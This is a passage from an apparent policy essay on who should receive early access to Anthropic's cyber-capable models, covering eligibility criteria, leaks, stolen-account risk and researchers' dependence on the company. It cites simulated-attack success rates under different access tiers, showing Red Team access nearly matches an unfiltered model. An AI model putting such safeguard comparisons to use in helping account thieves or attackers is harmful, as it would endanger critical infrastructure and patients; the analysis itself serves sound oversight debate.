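The question of who gets chosen also applies to the US government's trusted partners. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes the order's two aims in giving them early access: to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The laboratory could claim to serve both aims, but there is no published test for it to meet.

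The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards agency NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Without such criteria, it argues, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. For its June expansion, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. A laboratory that tests medical pumps would hardly count by that measure, because few people depend on its own computers. It could still qualify under criteria based on function, because it finds flaws in equipment that keeps patients alive.

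For a laboratory, the criteria might include whether it tests equipment whose failure could injure people, can secure its accounts and reports flaws to manufacturers. If officials turned it down, it could ask which condition it had failed. Officials could still write the conditions to suit large companies, and a developer could refuse to take part because the order is voluntary, but outsiders would at least be able to see if either happened.

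### Leaks, stolen accounts and company favour

Leaks can come from companies as well as researchers. Scorah and Petras write that the public first learned of Mythos because Anthropic accidentally exposed information through its own website system.

The danger from a stolen account depends heavily on its access tier. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 8% of the time with Defense Access and 68% with Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports 67.6% with no safeguards, so on this test a thief with a Red Team account would do about as well as one with an unfiltered model. Anthropic requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for Red Team Access, which would rule out a laboratory whose students work on their own laptops.

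Suppose 200 organisations have access, and each has a 1% chance of having an account stolen each year. On average, two accounts would be stolen a year. Giving access to 20 laboratories with the same risk would add one theft every five years. If the laboratories' risk were five times higher, they would add one theft a year, raising the total by half. With grants of $100,000 each, the laboratories could run 60 searches for flaws in total. If one search in ten found a serious flaw, manufacturers would learn of six.

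Those odds are invented, and one theft could do more damage than six patches prevent. The trade-off looks better for Defense Access, where a thief gains much less. It also improves with time, because criminals have little reason to steal an account once they can download a comparable model, while patches stay useful because hospitals may keep a pump for many years. It would be sensible to give laboratories Defense Access early and let them write exploits in a supervised facility until open-weight models catch up.

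Researchers' dependence on the company is harder to fix with better security. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also normally keeps users' data to watch for misuse, so it could see a critical study before publication. Nothing suggests that it has punished a researcher for an unfavorable result. But a research group that expects to ask for more credits next year may well soften its paper without being told to.

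In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hold the research credits and choose who receives them. Anthropic could still suspend an account that looked stolen, but it would have to explain the suspension to someone other than the researcher.
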